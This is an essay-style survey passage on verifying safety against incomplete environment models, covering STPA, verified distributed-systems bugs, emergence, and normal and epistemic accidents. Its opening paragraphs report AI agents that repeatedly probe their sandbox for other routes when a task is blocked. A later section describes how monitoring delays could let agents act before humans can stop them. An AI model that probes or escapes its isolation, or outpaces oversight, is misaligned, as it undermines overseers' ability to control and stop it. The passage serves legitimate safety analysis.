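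Agents also test these assumptions more persistently than other drivers on the road do, because an agent that cannot complete its task may try one route after another. A driver who brakes harder than a safety model allows is not looking for a weakness in the model. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. An agent can look for other routes without hostile intent. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

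The agent then works like a falsification tool, except that it searches the real system. As in the automatic-transmission benchmark, a searching agent may need only a few tries to find an opening that random behavior would almost never hit. The behavior of earlier agents is therefore weak evidence of what a more capable one will do, and a worst-case model is safer than a probability learned from past runs. Ciliberto and colleagues use a worst-case model of the agent but still have to rely on the isolation around it.

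### Systems analysis of loss of control

Some researchers apply STPA and related methods to the whole organization that runs the agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues, following Leveson, that a control loop involving AI can produce a loss even when every component works properly.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study a generic AI company that uses agents to write its own code. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. They argue that loss of control can result from how agents, reviewers, monitoring and company policies interact, so tests of the model alone may not reveal it. They reject fault trees because these look for failed parts, and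 they consider numerical risk estimates premature because no catastrophic loss of control has happened.

Besides STPA, they use two methods. One treats published safety policies as a design document and looks for gaps in it, and the other examines how everyday variation in people's work weakens safeguards. The policy review produced about 50 findings. No named person or team was responsible for several controls, including the authority to pause or restrict a system. One controller could expand an agent's deployment, but none had the power to reduce it.

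Delay was another problem. The analysis compares a 30-minute monitoring delay with the speed at which agents act. An agent that takes one action every five seconds would complete 360 actions before anyone received a warning, so a correct order to stop could still come too late.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so a control with no named owner may well have one inside the company. They acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different control structure and find different hazards. One of their hazards, safeguards that do not match a model's actual capabilities, fits the OpenAI incident well, but it is general enough to fit many accidents. Their model is deliberately abstract and treats sandboxing as part of a larger control loop. To find the shared package service, analysts would have to break that loop into individual services and identify what each one connects.

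## What environment models cost and what they leave out

Engineers can add a shared package service or a following car to a model once they have thought of it. But someone has to describe, check and maintain each addition, so in practice every model leaves something out.

### What published proofs assume

Most published proofs seem to stop close to the machine. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines under software control, such as cars and drones. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and they link the two with a formula:

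(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is the model in the proof, x is whatever engineers prepared in advance, such as training data, and Ĝ is the guarantee they proved for m and x. On the right, w is the real system, e is the environment it meets in operation, and G is the guarantee that should hold there. The assumption A is about u, the combination of m, x, w and e, because it is a claim about how well the model and the data match the world.

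In the two-car example, the follower in m reacts in 1.5 seconds, and a proof for speeds up to 17.1 m/s establishes Ĝ. A then includes the claim that real drivers behind the car react at least that fast. If they don't, the proof is still correct, but it supports no conclusions about the real road.

Li and colleagues gave each assumption one or more tags for its subject, 637 tags in all.

| Subject of the assumption | Share of tags |
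|---|---|
| How the model simplifies the system | 35.5% |
| Whether the model matches the real machine | 14.3% |
| Simulators, cost maps and other fixed tools | 10.0% |
| Environment and other agents | 7.1% |
| Starting conditions and operating range | 6.0% |
| Human behavior | under 6% |

The 7.1 percent comes to about 45 tags. Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27 percent of the guarantee tags, but few of the assumptions behind safety guarantees concerned perception. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. They cite one exception, in which the safety guarantee holds only if the system misses no more than a fixed number of measurements in any window of a given length. Engineers could test that condition or monitor it while the system runs.

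These figures only weakly support the complaint that proofs neglect the surroundings. The survey excluded research on how people interact with such systems, where most assumptions about people would probably appear. Its broadest tag, for how the model simplifies the system, may include assumptions about sensing or perception. Authors may also omit assumptions to save space, and a proof about a drone in an empty hall doesn't need assumptions about pedestrians. A count also gives every assumption the same weight, so the limit on how hard the car ahead may brake is one entry, even though the whole proof about following distance depends on it.

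More importantly, Li and colleagues could count only assumptions that the papers stated or implied. If nobody working on a proof thought of the car behind, the survey has no entry for it.

### Correct proofs in faulty surroundings

The survey also can't show how often assumptions turn out to be false. There is better evidence on this for ordinary software, because researchers can run a verified program in its real surroundings and look for failures. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers.

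| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The verified protocols | 0 |
| The layer connecting verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| The specification | 2 |
| The verification tools | 3 |

All 11 bugs in the connecting layer arose because the verified code relied on a false assumption about its surroundings. Chapar's algorithm, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but the servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. An old update that arrived a second time could overwrite a newer one.

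Three of Verdi's bugs appeared when a server that had been offline had to catch up. A server that had missed about 200 requests crashed because the message listing them was too big for its buffer. At about 2,500 missed requests, the message was too big to send, and the failed attempt stopped the leading server from responding to clients. After a fix for these two bugs, Fonseca and colleagues found that a server more than 500,000 requests behind made the leading server run out of a type of memory and crash. They warn that servers could crash this way one after another until the whole system was down.

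This comes close to an emergent hazard. The system uses several servers so that it can survive a crash, and they follow a correct protocol, yet one server's recovery could bring down the rest. The failing function came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The specification bugs are more like the missing guarantee about the car behind. IronFleet's software recognized duplicate requests and carried out each one only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard handling duplicates as part of the property they were proving.

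Fonseca and colleagues turned this trick into a tool that disables parts of a program and checks whether the proof then fails. Car engineers could likewise remove the rear-facing radar from their model. If every proof still passed, they would know that no guarantee depended on what was behind the car. But the trick works only for protections that already exist, so it would not help with a car that never had a rear-facing radar.

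The study partly supports both sides. Fonseca and colleagues searched the verified systems, including their protocols, for more than eight months and found no protocol errors, whereas mature unverified systems had many. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its connecting layer, which suggests that extending a proof outwards helps. The code where proofs met their surroundings was also short, typically a few hundred lines, and automated tests aimed at it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and the behavior of networks and disks is much better documented than that of drivers.

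### The price of another road user

The computation needed to extend a proof to a system's surroundings grows quickly with the number of agents in them. Suppose engineers divide a three-lane road into 50 positions per lane and allow ten speeds. Each car then has 3 × 50 × 10 = 1,500 possible states, and n cars together have 1,500ⁿ. The table shows how long a program would take to visit all of these states at a million per second.

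| Cars, including the ego vehicle | Joint states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 million | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 3.4 billion | 56 minutes |
| 4 | 5.1 trillion | 59 days |
| 5 | 7.6 quadrillion | 241 years |

Adding detail about each driver multiplies these numbers again. If every driver can be either attentive or distracted, five cars have 32 times as many joint states.

Real tools are much faster than this, because they process large sets of states together and skip those the cars cannot reach. They can also treat the other cars as interchangeable, which would cut the 241 years to about ten. Even with these savings, each new agent still multiplies the work.

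Contracts were meant to avoid this multiplication by letting engineers check parts separately. With five cars, an engineer could check the ego vehicle with each of the other four separately, which takes nine seconds in total at 2.25 million states per check. But these checks would miss any hazard that needs three participants, such as the conflicting instructions to three aircraft in the ACAS X study. Checking the ego vehicle with every pair of other cars takes six runs of 56 minutes each, or about five and a half hours, and checking it with every group of three takes almost eight months.

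The verification effort therefore depends heavily on how many agents must interact before the hazard appears. This is a problem for verification because the hazards that worry systems theorists are the ones that don't appear in small groups. Replacing the other cars with simple models reduces the effort, but only if an engineer already knows which interaction matters.

Seshia and colleagues add that traffic models need continuous motion and often probabilities, while most verification methods give only yes-or-no answers. Simulation avoids visiting every state, but it doesn't provide a proof.

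### Experts, data and upkeep

Describing the surroundings often takes more effort than the computation, because people with different knowledge have to agree on what they are describing. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) describe this for a German research project with four automated prototype vehicles in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*. They wanted each vehicle to monitor its own performance, and their process for deciding what to measure involves safety engineers, system architects, experts on individual functions, and coordinators.

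One example from Schubert and colleagues is a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The safety engineers may want the vehicle to monitor the probability that it fails to detect a pedestrian, but no sensor can measure that directly, so the experts on the detection software have to propose substitutes, such as the software's own uncertainty, the weather or the time of day. They report that communication between the groups remained a central challenge in the project. Their process covers only the quantities that a vehicle monitors, so modeling everything around the vehicle would presumably take more coordination.

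Engineers also have to compare the model with data. Suppose they want to assume that drivers take more than 2.5 seconds to react in at most 1 in 10,000 cases where the car ahead brakes hard. For 95 percent confidence, they need about 30,000 such cases with no slower reactions. If they find one slower reaction, they need about 47,000 cases in total.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of result in the form

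Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability describes what happens on the road, and the outer one allows for an unrepresentative data sample. In the reaction-time example, α is 0.0001 and δ is 0.05. These values show that the claim allows for some slow drivers and has a small chance of being wrong, which a fixed bound such as "drivers react within 2.5 seconds" does not show.

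If a fleet records one suitable case per 1,000 miles, it must drive 30 million miles to collect 30,000 cases. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, would need 15 weeks. But an average over all conditions can hide a problem on wet freeways at night. To support the assumption in each of the robotaxi example's eight combinations of light, weather and road type, the engineers need 30,000 cases for each, and collecting them for the rarest combination could take years.

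A system's surroundings also change after it is verified. Wilcox, Anton and colleagues (2016) called reverification "inevitable" in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, a talk on the first formal proof that Raft, the protocol behind Verdi, is safe. Fonseca and colleagues put Verdi's implementation at 54,000 lines, so even finding what a change affects can take time.

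When a car's environment changes, redoing the mathematics may be the easy part. Suppose new tires let the car ahead brake at 9 m/s² instead of 8. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, the safe following distance rises from 38.3 to 41.1 meters. But engineers have to notice the change before they can recalculate, and they have to collect new evidence that hardly anyone brakes harder than the new limit. A change in traffic law may require a new guarantee as well as new calculations.

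### Variables that nobody lists

More money and computing power do not help with a variable that nobody knows to include. Seshia and colleagues consider this a basic difference between verifying traditional computer systems and systems that use machine learning. The interface between a device driver and its surroundings is well defined, so engineers can list the variables that cross it and let each take any permitted value. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they write, it may be impossible even to define all the variables precisely, let alone all the behavior.

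The skid marks in the taxiing experiment were such a variable, and more data on weather and time of day would not have helped the first monitor handle them.

Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers actively collect data and keep updating the model, in addition to deriving assumptions from what the car itself senses. However, there seems to be no published estimate of how many kinds of rare situation a fleet has still not met after a lot of driving. Such an estimate cannot be made from mileage alone, because it also depends on how the rare situations are distributed.

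Suppose a fleet meets one strange situation per 100,000 miles in each of two cities. The first city has only 10 kinds of strange situation, and each occurs about once per million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, and each occurs about once per 10 billion miles.

| After 10 million miles | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Strange situations met | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different kinds met | 10 | about 100 |
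| Kinds not yet met | 0 | about 99,900 |

Suppose also that engineers can completely fix each kind of problem after a fleet encounters it once. The first fleet then has no unresolved strange situations left, while the second encounters them 0.1 percent less often. At two million miles a week, the second fleet would take about 96 years to drive 10 billion miles, and it would still not have encountered 37 percent of the kinds.

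Engineers can find out which city they are in by using the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method. The chance that the next situation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of situations seen. In the first city, the fleet has met every kind several times, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second, it has met almost every kind only once, so the estimate is close to 100 percent.

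The weakness of this estimate is that somebody has to decide what counts as one kind of situation. A towed pickup and a towed van could be one kind or two, and with enough detail every situation is unique. The estimate also covers only situations the company noticed, on the roads where it already drives.

However, a model can cover situations that no fleet has met. Adversarial models cover many of them, including the towed pickup in Phoenix, but lead to excessive caution. The number that matters for a proof is the number of unseen situations outside the model, which may be much smaller than 99,900.

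### STPA beside other hazard analyses

Systems theorists would reply that finding missing variables is a job for hazard analysis. A few studies have compared STPA with older methods. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to the same collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts examine each part of a system to work out how it could fail and what would happen if it did.

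FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, which Sulaman and colleagues merged into 30 different ones. Eleven of the STPA hazards corresponded to 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA entries were broad enough to match two each. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. (A diagram in the paper instead counts 13 shared hazards and 9 that only STPA found.)

Three of the hazards that only STPA found involved unnecessary automatic braking. The hazards that only FMEA found included a failed switch between automatic and manual braking, and an attacker imitating a sensor. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or lost signals. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods give similar results. Their findings do not fit the claim in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA found everything older methods found in every comparison, although that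 claim is about causal scenarios and the study mainly counted hazards.

A different person carried out each analysis, so the differences may come from the people as much as from the methods. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had about five years in research.

The counts also depend on how finely an analyst divides hazards. In three of the 22 STPA entries, the engine's torque will not be reduced, each time because a different signal is missing. Under the *Handbook*'s definition, these would be three routes to one hazard. Another analyst with the same understanding of the system could have reported fewer hazards, or more.

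Even a fair count would not show how many hazards both methods missed, but the method biologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping gives a rough figure. STPA found 13 of the 21 FMEA hazards, or 62 percent. If the 22 hazards STPA found are also 62 percent of all hazards, the total is about 36. FMEA found half of the STPA hazards, and the same calculation gives a total of 42. The two methods together found 30, so they would have missed between 6 and 12.

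This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that the two searches were independent. Both analysts worked from the same description of the system, so they probably missed some of the same hazards. Neither found a hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves little human input, but the driver is supposed to respond to a warning. The STPA entries include unneeded braking but don't mention a car behind.

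Other comparisons use criteria that do not show how much a method overlooks. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied the four methods to automatic emergency braking and judged them with a model of how people come to accept new technology, which is useful to a company choosing a method. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each function of a system fails. The comparison covered the analysis process, the treatment of interactions and the criteria for the resulting requirements, but a method can do better on all three and still miss hazards.

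A stronger test would be to give analysts the design of a system with recorded accidents, withhold the accident records, and count how many of the accidents they predict. The anti-theft device that stranded rental cars on a ferry would be a good case if the analysts had never heard of the incident and the system description did not mention ferries.

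## Whether emergent hazards are relative to a model or cannot be anticipated

If analysts in such a test failed to predict the ferry, they might have searched badly or faced a hazard that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Some researchers think an emergent hazard is one that a better model would have explained. Others think some behavior can be derived from a model only by simulating it, or that even careful engineers will hold some false beliefs until an accident exposes them.

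### Emergence as ignorance

Rushby begins with the usual idea that a system can have qualities that differ in kind from those of its parts and require a different language to describe. For example, a gas has a temperature, while its atoms have velocities. He calls a quality "resultant" if it follows straightforwardly from the parts, and argues that the same quality can be emergent under one theory and resultant under a better one.

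His example is a traffic jam. In a model where every car drives at its own preferred speed, no jam forms, so real jams look emergent. If modelers add the rule that faster cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slower ones and have to brake, jams follow from the model. The rule builds in what philosophers call downward causation, the influence of the whole (here, dense traffic) on its parts. More sophisticated models also predict phantom jams, which are standing waves in the traffic.

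Rushby applies this to failures that nobody predicted from a system's components, interactions or design. He suspects that most of them are merely unexpected, and traces them to three kinds of ignorance. Engineers may not know:

- all the requirements they will care about once the system is assembled
- everything that each component can do
- all the ways in which the components interact

Designers can be ignorant of a requirement because the language of the specification cannot express it. In one of Rushby's examples, the routers in a computer network become synchronized, which can degrade the network's performance. A single router cannot be synchronized, so a specification written for one router has no term for the problem.

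This view supports the verification side because it implies that a revised model could capture any emergent hazard. But the traffic rule is easy to write once people have seen traffic jams. Rushby acknowledges that the revision may be substantial, and that people can know a quality well long before they can explain it, as chemists did before quantum mechanics. He also thinks widespread emergent misbehavior is inevitable, because engineers build systems from components they do not fully understand and every analysis simplifies.

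Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini propose tracking ignorance as part of writing requirements. Engineers rate their ignorance as low, medium or high, use rules to combine the ratings, and consider replacing a poorly understood component if the combined rating is too high. This helps with ignorance that engineers recognize, but a rental company that had never thought of ferries would probably have rated its ignorance of how its cars move as low.

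### Behavior that only simulation reveals

The philosopher Mark Bedau describes a kind of emergence that does not depend on missing knowledge. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, contrasts it with strong emergence, in which a whole influences its parts through a causal power that does not come from the parts. He considers strong emergence logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and finds little evidence that any science needs it. Weak emergence has a more modest definition. A state P of a whole system is weakly emergent if

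P can be derived from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive. A living cell stays alive if two or three neighbors are alive, and otherwise dies. These rules determine everything that happens, yet nobody knows how to predict the fate of some small patterns without simulating them. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows irregularly and throws off smaller moving patterns called gliders. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

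Rushby regards weak emergence as another name for behavior that current theories cannot explain. Bedau had already argued that the need to simulate does not depend on what people know. Even a being with unlimited powers of calculation, he says, would have to go through the steps, though it could do so faster. However, he concedes that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's fate can be derived only by simulation. Someone might still find a shortcut, in which case Rushby would be right about that pattern.

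Other philosophers have questioned the concept itself. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from Wilson and others that a definition based on what can be derived describes people's knowledge rather than the world. Thorén and Gerlee, in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, worry that general laws about the whole system may provide the shortcut that the definition excludes, which could leave only chaotic systems as examples. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that computational irreducibility, a related idea, guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. Safety engineers do not have to settle this dispute, because a hazard they can find only by simulation today takes the same effort to find whether or not a shortcut exists.

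The Game of Life can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilize. The same is true of any environment model that can simulate a computer with unlimited memory. In principle, this limit does not apply to finite models. A 10 by 10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so every run must eventually repeat, but checking all the patterns one by one is impractical.

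However, the limit applies to arbitrary patterns, and engineers can choose what they build. Bedau notes that a little reasoning is enough to show that certain patterns never produce a glider, such as a grid on which every cell is alive, because all the cells die of overcrowding in the next step. Similarly, the RSS formula for following distance covers every way the car ahead might brake within its limit, without simulating any of them. Weak emergence therefore gives engineers a reason to prefer designs simple enough to prove safe, but it does not show that such proofs are impossible.

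For testing, the R pentomino shows how a simulation can end too early. Someone who stopped after 1,000 steps would not have learned whether the pattern keeps growing. Each run also covers only one starting pattern. Bedau suggests running many random patterns and measuring how often they quickly produce a glider, which gives a law of the form

prob(X is G) = k,

where X is a random pattern, G is the property of quickly producing a glider, and k is the measured frequency. This is the kind of result engineers get by sampling from a scenario program, and it likewise depends on how they generate the starting conditions.

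A road also differs from the Game of Life because things keep entering it from outside. Bedau says that predicting such an open system would require knowing every accidental change caused by contact with the outside world. The game has no hidden parts, so it shows that a system can surprise people even when their model of it is complete.

The conflicting instructions to three aircraft in the ACAS X study are a borderline case. The search found them by simulation, but a few sentences about which aircraft should pass above which are enough to explain them. By Bedau's definition, a hazard with such a short derivation is not weakly emergent, and Rushby would call it resultant.

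### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable because of how a system is built. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains the argument using the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture leaking from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cooling water. Backup valves that should have helped were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that showed this. Then a relief valve malfunctioned, and its indicator light misled the operators, who struggled to understand the reactor's condition.

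None of these events was remarkable by itself, and no large plant can eliminate them all. Perrow argues that systems with millions of interacting parts have so many possible rare coincidences that some will happen. For example, suppose a plant has a billion possible dangerous coincidences, each independent of the others and with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year. The chance that at least one occurs that year is about 63 percent. Perrow calls the result a normal accident, meaning that it is inevitable, not common. He thinks such accidents are more likely where interactions are complex and parts are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others.

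Many disaster researchers take a different view. Barry Turner studied a series of accidents and found that people had ignored warnings before each one. He called these accidents failures of foresight, which people could in principle have prevented. A group at Berkeley studied how aircraft carriers and air traffic control operate reliably under demanding conditions. Their work shows that complex systems can have few accidents, but this is compatible with Perrow's argument, since by his count only a small minority of accidents are normal accidents. Downer adds that warnings are easier to recognize afterwards, because before an accident the important malfunctions look like countless harmless ones.

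A worst-case model could have included the Three Mile Island accident, because engineers already knew that valves can stick and indicator lights can mislead. But a plant with 1,000 parts that can each fail has about 8 trillion combinations of five failures. A design required to survive all of them would almost certainly fail the proof, so engineers have to exclude some as too improbable. This is reasonable for one combination, as with the double faults in the self-checking pair. Perrow's argument is a reason not to exclude billions of them this way without adding up their probabilities.

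Rushby calls his diagnosis very similar to Perrow's, and describes partitioning and monitoring as ways to reduce complex interactions and tight coupling. He also suggests making components more autonomous, so that the system can adapt to what its designers did not know. But intelligent components may then thwart the system's goals, and his example is the pilots' actions on Air France flight 447.

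### Epistemic accidents

John Downer accepts Perrow's argument and adds another kind of unavoidable accident, the epistemic accident, which can arise from a single false belief. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, defines it as a system failure caused by a wrong design assumption that experts had logically consistent grounds to hold before the event.

His main case is Aloha Airlines flight 243. In 1988, an 18-foot strip of the Boeing 737's fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Salt water had crept between badly bonded metal sheets, and corrosion and metal fatigue had weakened them. Engineers already knew that some early 737s were prone to cracks, but they relied on two protections:

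- Cracks would grow slowly enough for routine inspections to find them.
- If the fuselage did tear, straps around each 10-inch panel would redirect the tear, so that a small flap would open and release the pressure safely.

The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches, less than a fifth of the length of the strip that came off. According to Downer, the designers had misunderstood how aluminum fatigues under this combination of manufacturing flaws, rivets and salty air. They had never experimented with that combination, and the safety tests left it out for the same reason.

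This is an instance of what philosophers call the problem of relevance. Any number of factors might affect a test's outcome, but testers can control only some of them, and they choose which based on the theories they already hold. Downer gives the example of a bacterium that a German company modified to turn plant waste into alcohol. The US Environmental Protection Agency first tested it in sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon put it into soil with living microorganisms, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. In effect, the sterile soil was an environment model with a component missing. People still dispute how close the bacterium came to causing harm outside the laboratory.

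The NTSB blamed the Aloha accident on the airline's maintenance program. The airline replied that the aircraft met all the regulator's requirements. Downer finds it telling that the airline faced few sanctions, if any, but lenient treatment is weak evidence that an accident was unforeseeable. Downer's better point is that the straps should have limited the damage even if inspectors missed the cracks. Both explanations can be right, because better inspections might have prevented this accident without correcting the false belief about how a fuselage tears.

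A second difficulty is deciding which beliefs were reasonable. Downer suggests that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident was partly epistemic, because the plant's flood defenses and the models regulators used to assess them relied on the same mistaken estimate of the largest possible earthquake. He acknowledges that seismologists may have known better by the time of the accident, which weakens the example. Relying on an assumption can thus become negligent decades after engineers had good reason to write it.

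Downer also argues in general terms that epistemic accidents must exist, because some accidents result from false beliefs about how a system works, and even the most rigorous beliefs contain uncertainty. The conclusion does not strictly follow, since all the false beliefs that have caused accidents so far could have been careless. But it is very plausible, and Aloha 243 is reasonable evidence for it.

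The argument does not imply that epistemic accidents are frequent. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer treats the reliability of civil aviation as remarkable because tests and models alone should not be enough to achieve it. Engineers also learn more from epistemic accidents than from normal accidents. Investigators of Three Mile Island already knew that valves stick, but after Aloha 243 engineers could correct a belief about aluminum and avoid repeating the accident. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more likely in highly innovative systems.

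### A safety goal with a remainder

Jennifer Black and Philip Koopman tried to measure how much of a safety goal escapes the goals of individual components. Black and Koopman (2008), in *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies*, developed a method for dividing a system's safety goal into subgoals that its components can achieve. "No collision" could be such a goal for an automated car, but it has no meaning for the brakes, the steering or the accelerator. In Rushby's summary, the division has the form

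G ⇔ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ X,

where ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". G is the system's goal, G₁ to Gₙ are the components' goals, and X is whatever else must hold. If the components' goals are enough by themselves, G is composable. If they are not, G is emergent, and engineers can still divide it partially and try to make X as small as possible.

In *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, Black and Koopman (2009) derived safety goals for the main subsystems of a semi-autonomous car and monitored both these and the whole vehicle's goals while the car was running. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the vehicle's goals but missed others, so meeting the subsystem goals did not guarantee meeting the vehicle's goals. Monitoring at both levels also revealed safety-related errors that people testing the car might not have noticed.

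In the missed violations, every monitored subsystem does its job while the vehicle as a whole violates its goal, which is how an emergent goal appears in practice. The result supports the systems theorists' objection to checking components alone. It also lets engineers track X by counting the vehicle-level violations that occur without a warning from any subsystem. This count can reveal missing interactions but not missing requirements, because it leaves out violations of any goal that nobody thought to monitor.

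Rushby objects that the scheme takes too simple a view of how local goals combine when components interact. An example from CPS Workshop's *Safety Critical Design Process (& ISO 26262)* (2011), to which Koopman contributed, helps show why. The car ahead speeds up to avoid a merging vehicle. In the car behind, the adaptive cruise control would speed up too, while the collision-avoidance system would slow down. Each system is safe alone, but joining their goals with "and" requires the car to do both. A contract could instead make the cruise control's guarantee apply only when the collision-avoidance system is not requesting the brakes.

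X also combines things engineers know with things they don't. For "no collision", it has to include how braking slows the car and what other drivers do, which verification researchers would put in an environment model. Some X always exists, because engineers could set X equal to G, so the formula does not explain why a goal is emergent. It is useful because engineers who use it must admit that the components' goals may leave something out, as the monitoring study found they did in a real design.

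### Three claims about models

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one:

1. Every hazard can be expressed in some model.
2. A given team will find that model in time.
3. A team can know that its model is complete.

Rushby's argument about traffic jams supports the claim that every hazard can be expressed, and none of the cases above refutes it. In Bedau's examples, everything follows from the rules for the parts. The events at Three Mile Island were individually ordinary, and engineers can now describe how salt water weakens a fuselage. Strong emergence would be the most serious challenge, but Rushby thinks modelers could handle even that by adding detail to the rules for the parts. However, a model written after an accident is enough to satisfy the claim. The claim therefore rebuts the objection that contracts cannot represent emergent hazards, but it does not show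 that accidents can be prevented.

Whether a team will find the right model in time is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the team and the system. Teams can fail because there are too many combinations to examine, as Perrow argues, or because engineers and testers share a reasonable but false belief, as Downer argues. Bedau's argument implies that even a team with the right model may not run the simulation long enough to see the hazard. The unheeded warnings Turner describes, however, suggest that many teams could have done better with what they knew. Leveson's evidence that most software-related accidents begin with unsafe requirements also concerns what teams usually overlook rather than what a model can express. Automatically deriving assumptions improves a team's chances, but only for variables already in the model.

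The problem of relevance most directly affects whether a team can know that its model is complete. One real behavior outside the environment model proves it incomplete, but no number of tests can prove it complete, because every test relies on assumptions about what matters. The Game of Life is an exception, because its inventor defined everything that can happen in it. Engineers can come close to such a full definition inside a partitioned computer, but not on a public road. Incompleteness is also a matter of degree. Holloway and Johnson's *Reducing Our Ignorance* treats software safety as mainly a question of what people know and how confident they can be in it. IET's *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems* advises engineers to put effort into deciding when they understand enough to act, since more analysis is always possible.

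The claims about timing and completeness also apply to STPA, because its control structure is a model. STPA does make the right model easier to find, since it directs attention to operators, maintenance and management. Applied to the 737, it could well have led analysts to ask what would happen if inspectors found a crack too late. The analysts would then have had to decide how bad that could be. If they had asked the aircraft's designers, the designers would have told them that the straps would keep any tear small.
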